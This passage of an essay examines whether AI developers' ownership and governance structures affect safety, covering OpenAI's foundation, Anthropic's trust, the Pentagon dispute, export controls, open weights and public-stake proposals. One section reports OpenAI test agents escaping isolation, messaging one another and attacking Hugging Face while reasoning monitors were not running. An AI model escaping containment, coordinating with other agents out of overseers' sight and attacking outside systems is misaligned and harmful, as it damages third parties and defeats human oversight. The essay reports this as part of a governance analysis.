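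Financial incentives can reconcile the two results. A reactor's owner loses income when an accident shuts it down, but a nursing home usually keeps its income when it cuts its nursing assistants' hours. The government provides three quarters of the average home's revenue, and patients respond little, if at all, to published quality ratings. Gupta and colleagues expect that private equity homes would behave better if payments depended more on how well patients did.

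The owners in these studies differed in how much they gained from cutting costs and how much they lost when something went wrong. Neither study compares private owners with public ones, since the utilities were mostly companies too and every nursing home in the sample was run for profit. An AI developer is like the reactor owner when a fault would drive away customers, and more like the nursing home when the harm would fall on outsiders or take a long time to notice. The reactor result is also less reassuring for AI because AI has nothing yet like the nuclear industry's detailed safety standards.

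### What secrecy did at Sverdlovsk

The owners in Hausman and Gupta's study could not easily hide a fire or a death from the authorities, but the Soviet military could. In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that a maintenance crew at a military anthrax plant had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent. At least 68 people died, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

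*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak from gravestones, autopsy notes, a list of families due compensation, and interviews, because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. It works out where 66 patients probably were during the day in early April. Sixty were in a narrow zone running south from the military site, and livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April and very rarely during the rest of the month.

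Because of the official story, health workers targeted the wrong cause. They disinfected kitchens, burned uninspected meat at checkpoints and put up posters about sick animals. They gave antibiotics to patients' households, but many victims had probably breathed in the spores at work. Eighteen of the patients Meselson and colleagues traced worked at one ceramics factory. The last recorded patient fell ill on 15 May, six weeks after the leak. If doctors had known that the wind had carried the spores, they could have used that time to find and treat people downwind. Health workers did vaccinate much of the surrounding district from mid-April, so it is hard to say how many more people could have been saved.

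Secrecy also kept the programme going. Boris Yeltsin, who ran the region for the Communist Party in 1979, later said he had believed the government was scrapping the laboratories, when it had only moved them. A new site in Kazakhstan made a deadlier strain. As late as 1988, Soviet doctors presented the meat story at scientific meetings in the United States, and Meselson called it plausible. In 1992, as president of Russia, Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

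A single case chosen because it was a disaster cannot show that states are more careless than companies. A company would also have wanted to hide an illegal weapons programme, but it would have found it harder to confiscate a city's hospital records and keep foreign investigators out for 13 years. A secret government AI project could have similar power to hide its first serious accident, and outsiders might not learn enough from it to prevent the next.

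### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI is the closest thing in AI to a plant that changed owners, because its structure has changed twice. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, to raise money. Investors' returns were capped at 100 times their original stake, and any profit above that would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

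On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The investors had no vote. But almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

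The board's announcement did not mention a safety problem, so this story is weak evidence that nonprofit directors are more careful, even though people often tell it as a cautious nonprofit's failed attempt to restrain a company. It better supports the view that careful directors might not get their way, since a board that wants to hold back a model also needs staff who will stay and a supplier that will keep providing computing power.

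In October 2025 OpenAI removed the limit on returns and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. California and Delaware had to approve the change and attached conditions. The most important one for safety, set out in the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), is that directors deciding safety and security questions may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not the financial interests of its shareholders.

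Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued over its move away from the nonprofit form. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claims after two hours because he had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026).

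Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, testified at the trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had met no resistance, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. The testimony appears in Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by a coalition that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public. So the committee has some influence, although the length of the delays and the reasons for them are not public.

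Two months after the trial, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

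Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable, which seems a fair reading of these dates. It is much less clear that the owner was at fault. The safety committee might have ignored warnings or never received them. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. Meta's and Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems, though the two companies have quite different structures.

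OpenAI's later behaviour is mixed. When it judged that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it slowed some training and promised new safeguards. But it had not changed its main safety policy since April 2025, although it had said it would review the policy at least once a year. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI was therefore working out protections for such a model after building it.

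The OpenAI Foundation's independence is also limited. In September 2026 all its directors except Kolter sat on the company's board. The foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and safety committee, and he will attend the company's board meetings only as an observer.

The foundation's financial stake in OpenAI may be a bigger problem than the overlapping boards. The stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, EconoTimes reports, and the foundation gave away about $41 million that year. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about 400 times what it gave away. The directors are supposed to ignore this when they decide about safety, but that would take unusual discipline, especially if they think the money would do a lot of good.

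OpenAI may also soon have public shareholders. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a listing but did not settle on a date, according to Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation would keep its powers after a listing.

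### Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's safety committee can intervene in a particular release, whereas Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works mainly by choosing directors. If the trustees thought a launch was reckless, they would have to persuade the board or replace the directors they choose. The launch could happen before they succeeded, and the trust does not choose enough directors on its own to outvote the others.

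Unlike OpenAI's foundation, though, the trustees don't lose money if a model is released late. A body that was as independent as the trust and could stop a release, as the committee can, would probably be a stronger check than either.

It is hard to tell how much the trust has changed Anthropic's behaviour. The company has restricted access to a model it considered dangerous, but its founders might have done that anyway. The trust was in place when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, so the trustees either accepted the decision or did not prevent it. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, a disagreement between the trust and the founders over an expensive delay would tell us far more about the trust's influence than anything in the company's documents.

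### Grades and resignations

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, publishes the best-known comparison of developers. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, independent experts graded eight companies on subjects such as risk assessment, safety policies and openness, using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five (xAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) got grades around D. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

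Of the eight companies, the top two were the only ones with a special body meant to protect the company's mission from its shareholders. If grades were unrelated to structure, those two would take the top two places one time in 28. But it is easy to find a pattern like this after seeing the grades. For example, the top three are also all American. Google and Meta are both listed companies whose founders hold most of the votes, yet their grades were clearly different.

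The grades also measure what companies publish and promise better than what they do. A developer that tested carefully but said little about it would score badly. OpenAI received its C+ before the Hugging Face attack, during which monitors that the company had called important were not running.

Staff see more than graders do, and some have left in protest. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, then estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. His estimate is consistent with Coxon's warning about extinction, but it does not support the charge that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly.

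David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The July attack supports Robinson's criticism, while Kolter's testimony and the slower training support OpenAI's reply.

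Resignations are a poor way to rank owners, because a company that hires many people who worry about extinction will probably have more public resignations than one that hires none. Still, both companies had adopted unusual structures to protect safety, and well-placed employees at both concluded that these were not enough.

### Finding a better comparison

There are so few frontier developers that almost any difference between them could be due to something other than ownership. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and then chose a corporate structure to match. If Anthropic is more careful, those worries may explain both the structure and the care. The same structure might achieve very little at a company whose managers had no such worries.

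Researchers could learn more about the effect of ownership by following each developer through a change of owners, because many of its people and habits stay the same. Anthropic has just gone public and OpenAI may follow, while Google's AI business was already part of a public company and could serve as a comparison. They could record how long each company tests a model before release, how often it delays one, how much computing power it uses for safety and how quickly it reports accidents. They would have to agree on the measures in advance and get the data from the companies. Otherwise, a company that began hiding its accidents after going public would seem to have become safer.

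Even then, researchers would have only two or three changes to study, compared with more than a thousand nursing homes. AI is also changing so fast that a company might test its models for longer because they had become more dangerous, regardless of who owned it.

Researchers would have a much larger sample if they studied the organisations that use AI. American hospitals, for example, can be public, nonprofit or for-profit, and many could buy the same diagnostic model. Researchers could compare how carefully hospitals test the model on their own patients, how quickly they install corrections and how many harmful errors they fail to catch, and see what changes when a hospital is sold. Such a study could be almost as good as the nursing-home research. But it would measure ordinary carelessness, and a hospital that takes good care of its own patients might still make a poor decision about a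 system that could harm millions of people elsewhere.

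## Does the legal owner stay in control?

Comparing owners is useful only if owners decide what happens to their systems. Nobody took over Anthropic in 2026, but the US government penalised it that year for refusing two military uses of Claude and separately made it take its best models off the market. Some other developers gave up control by publishing their models' weights. American developers may also have lost some control against their will when Chinese competitors trained on their models' answers.

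### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version of Claude in March 2025. The terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing offensive hacking, for example, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets with no person involved. That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to Judge Rita Lin's account in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

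In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to mass surveillance in principle. US agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly for practical reasons. He thought they might one day be essential for defence, but he considered current models too unreliable and offered to help improve them.

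On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential. A designation makes refusal expensive but leaves the decision to Anthropic, while an order under the Act would have overridden its refusal.

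Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the first threat. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic under two laws.

Anthropic had less practical control over Claude's military use than this argument suggests. Lin found that once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It had no technical way to enforce its terms, so the Pentagon could have broken them without Anthropic finding out. Anthropic did have the contract and control over how it trained each model before delivery. Training can limit how a customer uses a model. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the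 US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

The Pentagon banned Anthropic as a supplier overnight but needed more than half a year to replace it. It used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 20 November Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

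### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the designation before her, along with Trump's and Hegseth's broader orders. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. It thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges interfering in how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

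In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Officials had warned that Anthropic might sabotage Claude through hidden access, but they later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, an odd message to send to a company suspected of sabotage. Lin stressed that the department was free to buy its AI from someone else.

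Michael responded that Anthropic was "still" a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had a point, because the other designation remained in force.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. The law it applied covers any person who might "manipulate" how a product works, whereas the law in the case before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits the broader description, whatever Anthropic's motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

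The D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) also relies on two events. Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current operation had left the department unsure what to expect. The dispute is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to Lin, an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier, and Amodei had then confirmed that the company did not object to the operation.

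The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority noted that the department had tolerated Anthropic's campaigning for years, kept negotiating after Amodei called for limits on AI weapons in January, and acted only when he rejected the contract term. That timing supports the majority, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth went beyond ending the contract and tried to stop contractors from doing even non-military business with Anthropic.

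Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now penalise any contractor for enforcing lawful terms in good faith. National Law Review adds that a software company might qualify just because it can cut off customers who don't pay. This is a serious problem with the majority's reading, because every AI developer decides in training what its model will and won't do.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,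 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with the rest of the government.

### Who should decide on military use?

Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he and the Pentagon disagree about whether a supplier may rule out some uses in advance.

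Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and said the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what happens to the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a calmer case for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a military that depends on an AI supplier faces too much uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

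The Pentagon's argument is most convincing for decisions made during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested that the department could call to request an exception to one of its limits, but a commander under fire can hardly wait for a company's decision. The argument is less convincing for limits written into a contract, which the department can read before signing. The department had already worked under both limits for almost a year, and Amodei said that to his knowledge they had not slowed its use of Claude.

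Judge Gregory Katsas raised a harder problem at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Even if Anthropic cannot change a model it has delivered, the military will need a new one within months, and nobody can fully predict how that one will behave. Other developers' models are unpredictable too, and the department tests each new Claude model before using it. But tests can miss things, so an army can reasonably care whether the people training its AI disapprove of some of its missions.

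One argument for Anthropic's position is that "all lawful uses" offers little protection where the law is out of date, as Amodei thinks it is on surveillance. The officials who want to use the system also help decide how their agency interprets the law. Forethought's work on coups gives another reason to value a supplier's refusal. If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who can now refuse an order, a developer's limits on its use could replace a small part of that check.

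That would still leave a few founders deciding what an elected government's army may do. Anthropic's two limits were at least in writing. It would be much worse if a developer hid such limits in a model, because the army would then have a system with something like a secret loyalty.

A refusal also has little effect if another supplier agrees. If four suppliers each had an independent 70% chance of refusing to help with mass surveillance, all four would refuse only 24% of the time. In July OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound very similar to the ones the Pentagon punished Anthropic for. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised the same concerns,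 and a leaked memo attributed to Amodei called OpenAI's Pentagon arrangement "safety theater". Outsiders would need to see the full contracts to know how firm the limits are. If they are firm, the Pentagon gained rather little by changing suppliers.

### The models withdrawn in June

Anthropic could say no to the Pentagon, but it had no such choice in June, when the government restricted who could use its newest models.

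Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June. Three days later the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using it, according to *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it cut off everyone. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department's action forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

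The order applied only to foreigners, but it worked as a complete ban because Anthropic did not check its customers' nationality. A company that did might have kept its American customers. The order was also easy to enforce because Anthropic had kept the weights private. Everyone who used Fable had to go through a service that Anthropic could switch off, so the government had to deal with only one company.

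The withdrawal probably did little to reduce misuse. Fable is a restricted version of Mythos, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic had kept from the public. If Fable could help attackers, they lost access to it for 19 days, but so did defenders. Schneier on Security argues that such orders won't help because the problem is the general growth in AI capabilities, not any one model. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by six or seven months, so 19 days is about a tenth of the time society has to prepare. The delay could still have been worthwhile if Anthropic used it to fix a specific fault.

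The government's new influence may matter more than the 19 days. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although a June executive order had described early government access to models as voluntary. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not disclose how the arrangement works. A government that can stop a reckless release could prevent a disaster. But Anthropic was suing the same administration when it lost its models, and because the criteria are secret, it is hard to check whether the lawsuit played a part.

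### Copies that nobody can recall

The same order would have achieved very little against an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, because its developer, Moonshot, cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Moonshot could sue someone who broke the licence, but only if it could find them in a country whose courts would help. If it discovered that the model gave dangerous advice about viruses, it could publish a safer version but could not make anyone switch to it.

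A developer that keeps its weights private can change its mind and publish them later, but one that publishes them cannot change its mind. This is a good reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model would do 10 units of good if it is safe and 100 units of harm if it is dangerous, and that there is a 10% chance it is dangerous. On average, publishing it immediately is worth:

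0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

If a few months of testing would settle the question but use up a fifth of the benefit, the developer could publish only if the model turned out to be safe. That would be worth:

0.9 × 8 = 7.2

Real tests seldom settle the question, as Anthropic found in biology, so the advantage of waiting is usually smaller than this.

The danger from a released model can also fade, even though the copies remain. An old model becomes less useful to hackers as companies fix the flaws it can find. Biological knowledge probably stays dangerous longer, because developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone takes much more time than updating a browser.

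Losing control in this way also has benefits. Anthropic's customers lost Fable because of a decision in Washington, but a hospital running its own copy of Kimi K3 would not lose it that way. Open-weight release makes misuse easier, but it also makes it harder for a company or government to threaten to cut off access to AI.

Anthropic cannot recall the copies of Claude on classified networks either, but only people with access to those networks can use them.

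### Training on a competitor's answers

A developer can lose some of its advantage even if nobody gets its weights. In distillation, another developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model picks up some of the strong model's abilities without most of the research that produced them.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but a customer that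 uses it to build a competing model could break its contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose terms restrict this.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. The second view seems more plausible, because a developer still needs good engineers and a lot of computing power to turn another model's answers into something like Kimi K3. But neither side has published evidence that would settle the question, such as how well the same models would have done without answers from American models.

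Owners can keep some control over how their AI is used by choosing their customers. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But a company that has been cut off could still buy access through someone else, and a developer that sells answers to millions of people will find it hard to know what they all do with them.

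Distillation probably makes American developers less dominant, which reduces one kind of power concentration. It also shortens their lead, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. The copied ability may also lack the original safeguards, because the second developer can leave refusals out of its training data. If that developer then publishes the weights, an ability that Anthropic sold only under its own terms could end up in a model that can't be recalled and that anyone can modify.

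### Which powers moved

The four cases left different powers with the owner.

| Case | What the owner kept | What others had or gained | Likely effect on risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon dispute | The right to refuse two uses | The Pentagon runs its own copies, picks another supplier and penalises the refusal | More power concentration, if other suppliers accept those uses |
| June withdrawal | The weights | The government decides who may use the models | Slightly less misuse for 19 days, but more unchecked government power |
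| Open-weight release | Legal rights in the model | Anyone can run, copy and change it | More misuse, less dependence on one supplier |
| Distillation | The weights and the terms of use | Competitors get some of the model's abilities | More pressure to race, less dominance by a few American developers |

The dispute with the Pentagon depended heavily on who owned Anthropic, since another owner might have accepted the new terms. Anthropic's wealth also helped. The company told Lin's court that the full set of penalties could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, which a smaller developer might not have survived. But Anthropic's refusal could not control what the Pentagon did with other companies' models. In June, who owned the company mattered even less, because any American company would have had to obey the same order.

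In the first section's formula, *m* is the chance that the controller wants a catastrophe. The Pentagon is the main controller of a copy of Claude on a classified network, and whoever has downloaded Kimi K3 controls that copy. We can learn little about either controller by looking at Anthropic's shareholders and founders.

In all four cases, though, the developer still decided how to train its next model. That training mostly determines whether a system has the aims its developer intended, so who the developer is matters more for misalignment than for misuse. The Pentagon can replace Anthropic as a supplier, but it then depends on how well OpenAI or another company has trained its models.

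## Proposals to change who owns or controls AI

In June 2026, Bernie Sanders, one of the most left-wing US senators, and President Trump each suggested that the public could own part of the country's AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called this the strangest political convergence of the year. The two men wanted rather different things from a stake, which can bring a share of a company's profits, a say in how it is run, or both. A share of the profits affects who gets rich from AI, but only a say in running the company can directly change how long it tests a model or whether it releases it.

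### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 18 June. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The company would pay in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of every class of its stock. A company with a million shares would issue another million, and an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The tax would cover companies that make AI chips, run AI data centres or build advanced robots, as well as developers whose models took at least 10²⁵ operations to train.

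A public fund would hold the shares, and a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote them and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency. Nobody could sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit. The commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, so, like the trustees at Anthropic, they would gain nothing personally from an early release.

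Half of the votes is enough to block a decision but not to make one alone. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general vote through one special share. The fund would get as much of each class of stock as existing holders have, which would cut the special share's vote to about 25%. It would also get half of the stock that lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose directors, so the bill would weaken the trust too.

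Shareholders seldom vote on whether to release a model, so the fund would influence safety mostly through its directors, who could demand test results and question the managers. But the bill would forbid the commission to coordinate how rival companies compete. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce this when the fund's directors all have the same goals. The rule could also do harm if it were enforced. A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead. A shareholder with half of every developer could press them all to slow down together, but the rule would probably forbid this as coordination.

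Google and Meta would have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from everything else they do. The public could then own half of the company that makes Gemini without owning half of a search engine. But by Shavell's reasoning, a separate AI company would take less care than Alphabet does now, because it would have less to lose in a disaster.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend that much each year, so the payments would not be automatic.

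It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, no payment could require the fund to sell shares. If the cash came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive its half. OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money when Sanders introduced the bill, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The commission could choose to sell shares instead, but it would give up votes with each sale.

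Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI development, but the payments in his bill might also make voters less willing to do so. If a slowdown reduced the fund's value by a fifth, each person's payment would fall by about $200.

BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since it went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

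### Who would control the commission?

The president would nominate all seven commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation. Four would have to come from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the speaker of the House. Sanders's office describes these lists as bipartisan, but both leaders normally belong to the majority party in their chamber. For five of the seats, the leaders would have to consult the senior members of a committee, one of whom comes from the minority party, but they could ignore the advice. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

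Their independence would depend mostly on how easily the president could dismiss them. The bill would let him do so only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law that created the Federal Trade Commission had the same wording, as NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* shows. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill. The decision allows a president to dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

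Supporters of the bill could argue that the AI commission differs from the Federal Trade Commission. The Court classed the Federal Trade Commission's powers as executive because it fills in the details of laws, judges cases itself and sues in federal court, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains. The AI commission would mainly vote shares and manage a fund. The Court protected the independence of the Federal Reserve on the same day, so exceptions are possible. But the AI commission would sit inside the Treasury and use its votes to pursue public policy across an industry, which a court would probably also treat as executive power.

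If so, a president could fire any commissioner who voted against his wishes. He would still need congressional leaders to suggest replacements, but this would restrain him only if they were willing to oppose him. He could then influence half of the votes at every large American developer and its chip suppliers. Today a president who wanted to misuse those companies' systems would have to persuade or coerce several sets of founders and directors, who often disagree with one another.

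Some checks would remain, since private shareholders would keep the other half of the votes and the commission would have to publish its votes every three months. The government also already has a lot of power over developers, as it showed when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Even so, the bill as written would reduce the power of a few company leaders largely by adding to the president's. Dividing the shares among state pension funds, or among several trusts whose members the president could not dismiss, would spread that power better.

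### A share of the profits without a vote

The industry has discussed much smaller stakes. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI had been urging the Trump administration for about a year to consider a public stake, and people had mentioned figures of 1% to 5%. In July, Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) relayed news of talks about OpenAI's own shares.

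The US government has not yet taken a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. When TIME asked Trump in the autumn whether it might, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration as of July. Trump's model is the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, which did not include a board seat. That stake was worth roughly $41 billion by October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

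A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $62.5 billion at its recent valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a fund paid out 5% of the stake's value every year, each American would get about $9 a year. A stake of this size would do little to spread the wealth from AI, and without voting rights it would give the public no direct say over safety.

A government stake in an AI company could affect safety indirectly, by changing how the government treats the company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a state cannot credibly be a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless those roles are strictly separated. He suspects that AI companies may welcome a small public stake as political insurance, since it could cost them less than tough regulation or a break-up. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically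 important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, reports that Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute also thinks a government cannot stay neutral towards a company it partly owns.

This objection is stronger against government stakes in particular companies than against a stake in the whole industry. The US government already has a financial interest in every profitable company because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so another 5% would not greatly change its interest in the industry as a whole. But if it owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, officials choosing a supplier or investigating an accident would have a reason to favour OpenAI.

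Kalash would hold any government stake in an AI company through a separate fund, outside the ministries that buy or regulate AI, and would cap or suspend its voting rights. Companies would get no protection from lawsuits and no advantage in government purchasing. With these rules, a small stake would probably do little harm, but it would leave safety entirely to regulators and courts.

A government can also get a say in a company's decisions without sharing in its profits, by holding a golden share. This gives it a veto over certain decisions, however small its financial stake. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the Trump administration used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A golden share in an AI company could let a public body block the release of a dangerous model without giving it a financial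 interest in the release. But the US Steel case shows how easily officials could use such a veto for purposes other than safety.

| Arrangement | Public share of profits | Public say over safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders bill | Half | Half of the votes, plus directors |
| Non-voting stake in OpenAI | 5% | None |
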